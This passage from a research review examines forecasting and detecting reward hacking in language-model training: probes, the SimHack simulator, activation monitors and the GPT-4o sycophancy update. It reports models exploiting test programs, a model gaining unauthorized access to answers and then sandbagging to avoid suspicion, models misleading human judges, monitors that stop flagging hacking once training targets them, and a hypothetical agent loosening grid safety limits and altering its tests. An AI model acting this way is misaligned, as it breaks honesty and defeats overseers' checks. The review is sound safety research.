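The three kinds of knowledge developed in order. The model's assessments of correctness passed a threshold of 0.25 at about step 27, its predictions about the evaluator at step 47 and its explanations of the mechanism at step 103. Beigi and colleagues defined onset as a sustained hacking rate of 25%, which the model reached at about step 164. The combined probe score had passed 0.35 some 40 steps earlier, at about step 124.

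The model's written reasoning during training left out about a third of the understanding of exploits that the direct questions brought out, so a developer who read only the reasoning would have underestimated what the model had learned.

To test whether the probe adds information beyond the current hacking rate, the researchers grouped 200 checkpoints from before the onset by probe score and current hacking rate. The table gives each group's average hacking rate 20 steps later.

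| Probe score | Now hacking under 5% | Now hacking 5–15% | Now hacking 15–30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Middle | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

Checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time but scored high on the probe averaged a 37% hacking rate twenty steps later, compared with 25% for checkpoints that already hacked 15% to 30% of the time but scored low. A developer who watched only the hacking rate would have misjudged which group would go on to hack more.

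This is the clearest evidence so far of a signal that rises before an exploit spreads, but the comparison doesn't test whether a checkpoint's step number would have predicted the next 20 steps just as well. It might have, because probe scores rise during training and the high-scoring checkpoints were probably later ones. A fairer test would compare checkpoints from the same step in different runs. The 0.35 threshold is also descriptive, because Beigi and colleagues chose it after seeing the full curves, though they report that the probe still rises first with nearby thresholds.

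A threshold might not carry over to another model either. The researchers repeated the training with models of different sizes and families, and these are some of the results at the end of training:

| Model | Probe score | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.10 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.62 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.78 | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.82 | 48% |

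Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest probe score but hacked no more than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored much lower. Beigi and colleagues suggest that Llama understood well how to hack but that its earlier safety training restrained it. The probe measures whether a model could exploit its evaluator, and a model can have that ability without using it.

In another experiment, the researchers switched the coding model to the gold reward at step 180, when it was hacking about 40% of the time. Hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps, but the probe score stayed near 0.73. When they restored the flawed reward after 80 steps, hacking passed 25% again in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A high probe score during the gold-reward training would have been a false alarm for that run, but it would have correctly predicted that hacking would return if the developer reused the model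 in a flawed environment.

Beigi and colleagues also looked for the same knowledge in the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Signs of each kind of knowledge appeared there a few training steps before they appeared in the model's replies. But the researchers had identified the relevant patterns using a checkpoint from step 200, after hacking had become common, which a developer in the middle of a first run would not have.

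It is uncertain whether the probe would work on an unknown exploit. Its questions are general and don't name any flaw, but they ask about solutions containing exploits the researchers already knew. A model could discover a quite different exploit while its replies about these solutions stayed the same. There is some evidence of transfer, because the activation patterns still worked fairly well on a kind of exploit left out when the researchers built them. But all three exploits cheat the test program, so this shows transfer only between similar exploits.

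### Simulating a training run before starting it

Deng and colleagues try to forecast the onset of exploits before the run begins, which would let a developer choose safer settings. Their main environment uses 992 programming problems. In the prompt, the model is told that a particular test function will evaluate its code but is not shown that function. It can therefore write its own, easily passed version and earn the full reward. In a second environment, the reward depends only on the examples printed in the problem, so the model can copy their answers into its code.

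The starting model's hacking rate predicted the onset poorly. Some models that hacked more at the start took much longer to reach the onset, and the same model reached it at very different times when the researchers changed the order of the prompts, the learning rate (the size of each update) or the number of outputs per prompt. Deng and colleagues therefore built SimHack, which simulates these effects over a whole run. For each prompt, it tracks only the probabilities that an output is correct, a hack or something else, rather than the language model's billions of parameters.

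The procedure has these steps:

1. The researchers sample the starting model many times on every prompt (1,024 times in the main environment) to estimate the three probabilities.
2. They carry out ten full training runs with a smaller model, recording the result of every output, and fit the simulator to these runs.
3. For the planned run, the simulator selects prompts in the planned order and randomly draws the planned number of results for each from its current probabilities.
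4. It compares the rewards within each group, as GRPO does, and uses them to update the probabilities for all prompts.
5. It repeats the drawing and updating until the end of the planned run and notes the first step at which at least half of the outputs are hacks.
6. It simulates the whole run 100 times, which gives a range of likely onsets.

The update in the fourth step works on logarithms of odds. For each prompt, let Δ be the change so far in the log odds of a hack, compared with an output that is neither correct nor a hack. Leaving out some smoothing between steps, the rule is

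$$\Delta_{t+1} = (1 + \eta A_t)\,\Delta_t + \eta\, b_t$$

where η is the learning rate. The term $A_t$ strengthens or weakens changes that have already happened, and $b_t$ adds a new push from the latest results. The simulator calculates both from learned numbers that describe how a result on one prompt affects each of the others, so a successful hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on problems that were not in the batch. Correct outputs have their own Δ and follow the same kind of rule.

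Because the rule changes log odds, a steady increase in Δ for hacks can produce a sudden rise in their share of outputs. Suppose a prompt starts with 20% correct outputs, 1% hacks and 79% other outputs, and Δ for correct outputs has risen to 1. Hacks then make up 13% of outputs if their Δ is 3, and 53% if it is 5.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, all trained with the same settings. They then used it to forecast the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight sets of settings, and checked each forecast against ten real runs. As a baseline, they used five of the real runs to predict the other five, and averaged over many splits.

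| | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation with the real order of onsets | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Penalty for errors in the early-onset estimate | 7.9% | 8.3% |

If the true median onset were at step 200, an 11.3% error would be about 23 steps. It is not very surprising that the simulator did better than real runs, because onsets vary so much between identical runs that a median from five of them is unreliable, while the simulator can repeat a run 100 times. Both methods also had an error of exactly zero in one of the eight settings, which used a lower learning rate, apparently because hacking never reached half of the outputs in the simulations or the real runs. Correctly predicting that is useful, but without this setting the average errors rise to 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the real runs.

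The last row of the table matters most to a cautious developer. It scores forecasts of the 20th percentile, the step by which one run in five has reached the onset, and penalizes a forecast that is too late four times as heavily as one that is too early. SimHack had almost no advantage on this score on average. It did better than five real runs for four of the settings and worse for three.

The forecasts carried over to changes in four conditions, each of which enters the simulation differently:

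- **Model size.** The larger model supplies its own starting probabilities, but the simulator assumes that it then learns from results in the same way as the small one.
- **Learning rate.** The simulator makes each update larger or smaller in proportion.
- **Outputs per prompt.** It draws more results, so rare hacks turn up sooner. The errors in the median onset were 19% with 32 outputs per prompt and 8% with 64, after fitting on runs with 16.
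- **Prompt order.** It follows the new order. Errors ranged from 8%, when the prompts most prone to hacking came first, to 18%, when they came last.

The simulated curves did not always match the real ones closely, but when a setting changed, they usually shifted in the same direction. The largest model tested had only 4 billion parameters, so the assumption about model size has not yet had a demanding test.

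Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose between prompt orders. They designed several orders to delay hacking, then tested the four most promising in real runs. On average, hacking began 96.6% later than with four ordinary orders, and the model produced slightly more correct code before the onset. This somewhat overstates the benefit, because one of the ordinary orders put the prompts most prone to hacking first. Still, the simulated and real onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79 across all eight orders, so the simulator was useful for separating better orders from worse ones.

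Training on easy problems first, a common practice, led to early hacking. The researchers suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for late in training, when the model finds few correct solutions to compete with a hack. This fits how GRPO works, since it reinforces a success most strongly when it is the only one in its group.

The method can save computing time. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours (hours of computing on one graphics processor), compared with about 49 for a single run of the larger model, but after the initial sampling the developer can simulate many plans with almost no further computing.

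To use SimHack, however, the developer must already have found the flaw, built a detector that labels every output as a hack or not, and let a small model exploit the flaw in complete training runs. The new run must also use the same collection of prompts, because the simulator learns a separate set of effects for each one. If the starting model produces no hacks on a prompt, even in 1,024 attempts, the simulator substitutes a small positive probability, so the forecast depends partly on that arbitrary value.

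An exploit that nobody has seen would have no label, so the simulator would count it as correct or as something else. An exploit that only the larger model can find would not appear in the small runs. SimHack is therefore a way to manage a known flaw that a developer cannot easily remove. Deng and colleagues consider this situation common, because training environments are becoming harder to repair, and punishing a model whenever a detector catches it hacking can teach it to hide the hacking.

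### Recognizing hacking that has already begun

Other tools are meant to detect hacking as soon as it appears. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) built a monitor before the model had learned to hack, then used it unchanged on a later version. They studied a 20-billion-parameter model on competition programming, where the test program had much the same flaws as in Beigi and colleagues' work. The instructions described the flaws and told the model not to use them. Before reinforcement learning, only 5 of 1,995 responses were hacks. After 360 training steps, a simple pattern check flagged 970.

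Because the original model almost never hacked, the researchers had another AI model write about 1,000 examples. Roughly half carried out an exploit, a quarter considered one and rejected it, and a quarter solved the problem without mentioning any. They fed these texts through the original model and recorded its activations. They then trained a small network to compress the activations at each point in the text into 128 numbers that predict the 128 numbers at the next point. The first number also indicates whether hacking was under way.

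On the later model's own responses, the monitor scored a randomly chosen token (a word or piece of a word) from a hacking passage higher than one from an ordinary passage 99.5% of the time. Among 553 responses, a rule that flagged any with at least 20 high-scoring tokens caught every hacked one and raised 14 false alarms. Ten of the 14 falsely flagged responses contained reasoning about hacking, including one in which the model decided on an exploit but ran out of space before submitting any code.

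These results show that a developer can prepare a detector in advance, but they do not show when exploits will begin. In a version of the monitor trained without labels for hacking, the internal numbers began to shift toward patterns associated with exploits shortly before the first hacking passage in a response. That gives a warning within a single answer, but a developer would want one many training steps ahead.

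Counting flagged responses could still reveal a rise in hacking while it is rare, but false alarms make this harder. Fourteen false alarms among fewer than 553 honest responses is a rate of at least 2.5%. At that rate, the original model's 1,995 responses would include about 50 false alarms, compared with five real hacks. The original model might produce fewer false alarms because it may discuss exploits less often, but a developer would need to measure its false-alarm rate before treating a few flags as a sign that hacking is increasing.

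The researchers built the monitor from examples of the three flaws they had in mind, so its success is little evidence that it would catch other kinds of exploit. Some of the false alarms came from responses that gave up and returned the same answer to every question, a shortcut that was not one of the three flaws. The monitor mostly reacted to later passages where the model admitted that its answer would fail, which is at best a weak sign that it recognizes cheating in general. The monitoring test also covered only one model update, and the monitor came from a single training run.

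A monitor can also stop detecting hacking if developers train against it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalized the model directly for high monitor scores, and by step 720 the original monitor no longer flagged known examples of hacking. When they instead used the scores to adjust the reward, hacking stayed near zero and the monitor still flagged nearly all of the known examples.

Wang and colleagues tested a detector that had to find the shortcut and when it began, without access to the gold reward or any description of the added flaw. The detector is a language model with tools for reading and analyzing training logs. Over the six hacked runs, its estimates differed from the reference onsets by an average of 20 steps, and most of that error came from the gradually spreading layout. Simpler monitors, which judged samples from 16 checkpoints one at a time, missed three of the six runs.

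The agent succeeded by comparing early and late outputs, noticing what had changed, and searching the steps in between. This method could work for an exploit nobody has thought of, if it leaves visible traces in the text. However, the test left out the two runs without hacking, so it does not measure the rate of false alarms. The agent also had the complete log of each run, including the steps after the shortcut had spread, and it might have taken much longer to notice the change during training.

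## From measured curves to more capable systems

Researchers have mostly tested forecasts of overoptimization on small models, where a missed turning point costs little. A forecast would be worth far more for a system that could do serious damage, and there is a hopeful argument that developers could have one:

1. Proxy rewards fail along regular curves.
2. Developers can measure those curves on systems too weak to be dangerous.
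3. The curves extend to stronger systems.
4. The gold reward tracks what people want.
5. Developers would therefore see a dangerous failure coming and stop.

### How regular the curves are

The best evidence for the first step is still Gao and colleagues' 2022 formula for best-of-*n*, which held well beyond the data they had fitted it to. The same rise and fall appears in newer kinds of training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini grading each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded answers to a separate set of questions, with the stronger model's grades used as the gold reward. On medical questions, the largest model's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28%, while its proxy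 score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. On science questions, the gold score peaked near step 200 and fell by more than 21 points.

The peaks came at similar times, but the science decline was about seven times as deep as the medical one. A developer who had measured only the medical run would have predicted the science peak fairly well but badly underestimated the decline after it.

Yang and colleagues ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that a trick that satisfies one criterion is not rewarded every time. On science questions, ignoring half of the criteria cut a 21.5-point fall to 16.4 points, but the peak stayed near step 200. Dropping near-duplicate criteria together helped a little more. If three criteria repeat one requirement and each has a separate 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only one time in eight, and otherwise the trick is still rewarded.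 The method reduces the loss from stopping late, but the developer still has to find the peak. The researchers ran nearly every setting only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Abrupt exploits are less regular, since their onsets vary widely even between identical runs.

The second and third steps also have some support. A simulator fitted to a small model's runs predicted the onset of hacking in a larger model, and the two sizes of language model in the 2022 experiment peaked at almost the same KL divergence. But in both comparisons the larger model was less than seven times the size of the smaller one, and tests on a small model can reveal only the exploits that model can find.

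### Models that target their grader

Gao and colleagues warn that the curves could stop holding if a model actively manipulates its proxy, which is called adversarial failure. They considered their 2022 models too weak to do this, so they did not expect their curves to capture it. They suggest that it may come with sudden changes that break the trends.

In the 2022 formulas, gold reward depends only on the optimization distance and two coefficients. A model that can work out how its evaluator judges could directly exploit the evaluator's errors, or behave well only when it expects to be checked. Its gold reward would then also depend on what it had learned about the evaluator, which the formulas don't include.

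Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos. A model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers. It then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks", so its score alone would not have revealed what it had done.

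Højmark and colleagues, a team from Apollo Research and OpenAI, also developed a way to measure how much a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They trained two copies of the model on invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Both copies then faced a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. They applied this method to checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

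| Checkpoint | Documents imply that the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents imply that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model also increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers during training, while its response to conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. It is too early to extrapolate, because the trend's strength varied between evaluations and the promise-breaking comparison uses only two checkpoints. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be a poor test, because models can recognize the setup. In one case, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user preferred.

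As long as the grader rewards what the developer intends, a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves the same as one that pursues the developer's intention, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. The gold reward could therefore rise smoothly until the model encountered a case, in training or deployment, where the grader rewarded something the developer didn't intend.

One bad forecast would not be enough to show that adversarial behavior had made the fitted laws fail, because a small error in the coefficients can move the predicted turning point a long way. Stronger evidence would be a series of forecasts, made in advance for the same reward model, in which more capable language models reached the turning point earlier than predicted by a growing margin. A more direct test could use Højmark and colleagues' method to create copies of a model at about the same optimization distance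 but with different beliefs about what the grader rewards. The 2022 formulas would predict about the same gold reward for each copy, so a large difference would contradict them.

Probes for the information a model encodes about its evaluator might give an earlier sign of overoptimization. In Beigi and colleagues' experiments with three model families, versions that began with instruction training ended with higher probe scores than base versions (0.82 versus 0.65 for Llama 3). Ordinary instruction training may therefore improve a model's ability to predict what an evaluator will accept.

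### When the gold reward is wrong too

Gao and colleagues' experiments leave out the gap between the labels people give and what people want. Their example of this gap is a simulated robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball without grasping it. A curve based on that feedback would have kept rising as the hand got better at fooling people.

Yang and colleagues argue that a biased judge could not have produced the declines they measured. Let *G* be the average gold score, *T* the average true quality and *b* the judge's average error, so that *G* = *T* + *b*. Between any two points in training,

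$$\Delta G = \Delta T + \Delta b$$

If the judge is ten points too generous to every answer, *b* never changes and Δ*b* is zero. The whole curve sits ten points too high, but it still rises and falls with true quality, so it peaks in the right place. The same holds for a judge that is too harsh by a constant amount.

Yang and colleagues concede that the argument fails if the gold judge's error changes during training. For such a change to explain the science result, the judge would have to have become about 22 points harsher on the later answers. That seems unlikely, especially since the late answers were largely repeated headers and placeholder lists, and all hit the length limit. The medical decline was only about three points, so a modest change in the judge's error could explain it.

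A fixed bias in this argument means the same error on every answer, which is a much narrower condition than a fixed preference. Suppose a judge always scores flattering answers 20 points too high. If training raises the share of flattering answers from 10% to 60%, the judge's average error grows from 2 points to 12. True quality could then fall by 5 points while the gold score rose by 5, even though the judge's standards had not changed.

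Errors in this direction are more worrying because optimization favors outputs that the proxy overrates, and a gold judge with similar preferences will overrate many of them too. If the gold score falls while the proxy score rises, that is therefore fairly good evidence of a real decline, but a rising gold score is weaker evidence of improvement. Afrin and Shihab proved that disagreement among judges cannot reveal an error that all of them make, so adding judges helps only if they don't share those preferences.

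Human judges have the same problem. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They paid people to judge whether the outputs were correct, allowing three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. The researchers had reliable answers to check these judgments against.

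| Task and training reward | Change in human approval (percentage points) | Judges' error rate before training | Judges' error rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the tests the judges devised. A developer who used these approval ratings as the gold reward would have concluded that training was going well.

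The models were small by current standards and the judges had little time, so more time or better tools might have reduced the errors. Still, Wen and colleagues used standard training and did not try to make the models misleading. The programming reward also shows how a proxy and a gold reward can share a weakness. The researchers chose two simple tests as the proxy because their judges tended to check programs with a few simple tests.

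### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar happened in a commercial product, ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to the GPT-4o model that reached all users on April 25, 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

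Before release, offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared sets of prompts, had generally given good results, including those that tested behavior. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. No evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company launched the model because of the positive user data, and later called this the wrong decision.

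OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together caused the problem by weakening the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. One change was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI also uses these ratings to judge its A/B tests. The training reward and one of the main checks on it therefore probably had the same bias, so good A/B results gave little independent reassurance.

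OpenAI published no reward curves for this update, so outsiders can't tell whether training passed a turning point or the new mix of rewards made the model worse from the start. In either case, a forecast based on the measures OpenAI consulted would have missed the decline, because those measures did not show it.

A developer who suspects a particular bias can test for it before training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) that under weak optimization, a model becomes more sycophantic if the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average score than correcting ones. They took prompts in which a user states a false belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then ran best-of-*n*, and sycophancy increased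 with *n* on those prompts and decreased on the others.

This does forecast the direction of change from measurements taken before optimization. Under strong optimization, though, a few extreme scores can reverse that direction. Suppose half of the starting model's answers agree with the user and the other half correct the user. Correcting answers all score 1, while agreeing answers score 0, except for one in a hundred that scores 6. Correcting answers score higher on average, and with a KL penalty of strength 2, the best possible model agrees only 42% of the time. If the developer weakens the penalty to 1, it agrees 65% of the time. The check also requires a way to detect agreement and, above all, someone who thinks to look for it.

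The GPT-4o release also bears on the last step of the hopeful argument. OpenAI went ahead despite a warning because the warning was an impression and the quantitative results were favorable. It recognized the problem by Sunday, April 27, adjusted the model's instructions that night, and on Monday began a return to the previous version that took about 24 hours. It also committed to blocking future launches over behavioral problems, even when the evidence is qualitative. The recovery was quick because an earlier version was available and returning to it could stop the harm. A developer can't count on a rollback to do that if the system can cause irreversible damage.

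### Capable optimizers with poor objectives

Passing a turning point is not in itself a catastrophe, since a system past its peak may still be better than no system. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the distinction precise with two reference values. The baseline value, $V^{\emptyset}$, is how well things go if nobody deploys the AI. The orthogonal value, $V^{\perp}$, is how well they go if the world develops in a way unrelated to human preferences, as though the benefits of past human effort had vanished. Performance *V* is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

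$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}$$

In the paper's simple grid-world example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. A system whose value peaked at 9 and then fell to 8 would have overoptimized but would still be better than no AI. A system whose value fell to 3.9 would have undone half of the baseline's advantage over the orthogonal value, which makes it catastrophic to degree 0.5.

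Earlier in the year, the same researchers gave conditions under which a capable optimizer of a poorly specified objective causes a catastrophe. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), a designer supplies a proxy reward that scores outcomes, however the agent brings them about. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses whichever policy earns the most expected proxy reward. The researchers prove that performance can stay above a safety threshold $V^{\dagger}$ only if the proxy carries enough information about the true reward:

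$$\text{information} \ge \frac{1}{p}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^{\dagger})\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\varepsilon)\big)$$

Here *p* is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about the single most attainable outcome if it tried. The small number ε reflects how much true reward an agent would earn by optimizing an objective unrelated to human preferences. The KL term compares two biased coins that land heads with probabilities $V^{\dagger}$ and ε.

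Roughly, the proxy has to identify a safe outcome, which takes more information when safe outcomes are rarer. Any one safe outcome may be unattainable, so the proxy has to identify about 1/*p* of them. If $V^{\dagger}$ is 0.5, ε is 0.01 and *p* is one in a million, the proxy needs about 2.3 million bits. A human comparison of two outputs supplies at most one bit, so it would take millions of comparisons to supply this information without another source.

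That is demanding but possible. Marklund and colleagues argue that the real requirement is prohibitive, because the list might contain millions or billions of outcomes, each taking terabytes to describe. These figures are illustrative, and the bound depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long a full description of one would be. For the KL term to reach a terabyte with the same threshold, ε would have to be about 1/2^(16 trillion). Safe outcomes might be that rare among all possible arrangements of the world, but most of those arrangements are disordered, and a fairly simple rule could exclude most of the disordered ones.

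The theorem rules out such shortcuts by assuming that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. Learning that one blackout is bad would not help predict whether the next one is. Reward models are useful only because this assumption is false. Marklund and colleagues relax it by letting outcomes fall into known groups that share a reward, with no relation between groups, and argue that the requirement would still be enormous. Even this version excludes preferences that apply across groups, such as wanting people to stay alive. They leave other forms of generalization to future work, and the conclusion that the requirement is prohibitive depends heavily on the results of that work.

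The theorem also assumes that what people value is independent of what the agent can attain. The researchers' later paper gives reasons to doubt this. People have shaped the world to suit themselves, and they evolved to need things that were already there, such as oxygen.

Two further assumptions limit how far the result applies to current practice. The first is that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment, but developers can update a reward model as they see what the agent does. The second is that the agent finds the policy that exactly maximizes the proxy. In practice, developers usually stop training early and deploy the model with fixed parameters. Marklund and colleagues suggest continual updating as a remedy, and leave open the question of when systems with fixed parameters are safe.

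They also prove that limited capability can bring gains, a result they call Goldilocks' law. The agent starts from the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true reward, and a KL penalty keeps it close to them. If some of these starting policies are better than others, then for any amount of information, however small, some combination of proxy and optimization strength improves on the starting value. As with sycophancy, the effect of weak optimization depends only on what the proxy favors on average, so a proxy that tends to favor the better policies is enough.

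Neither theorem predicts the point at which optimization becomes harmful. Goldilocks' law guarantees that some suitable proxy and some safe strength of optimization exist, but it doesn't establish whether a developer's own proxy is suitable or how much optimization will keep improving results. The catastrophe theorem describes an agent that optimizes fully, and doesn't specify the level of capability at which performance crosses the threshold. Developers also have no established way to measure ε or *p* for a real system.

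One example from Marklund and colleagues is a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its proxy reward is based on the number of outages and whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. A weak agent would struggle to get any change accepted, but a highly capable one might notice that most outages are protective shutdowns, loosen the safety limits that trigger them, and alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. There would be fewer outages, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout would grow.
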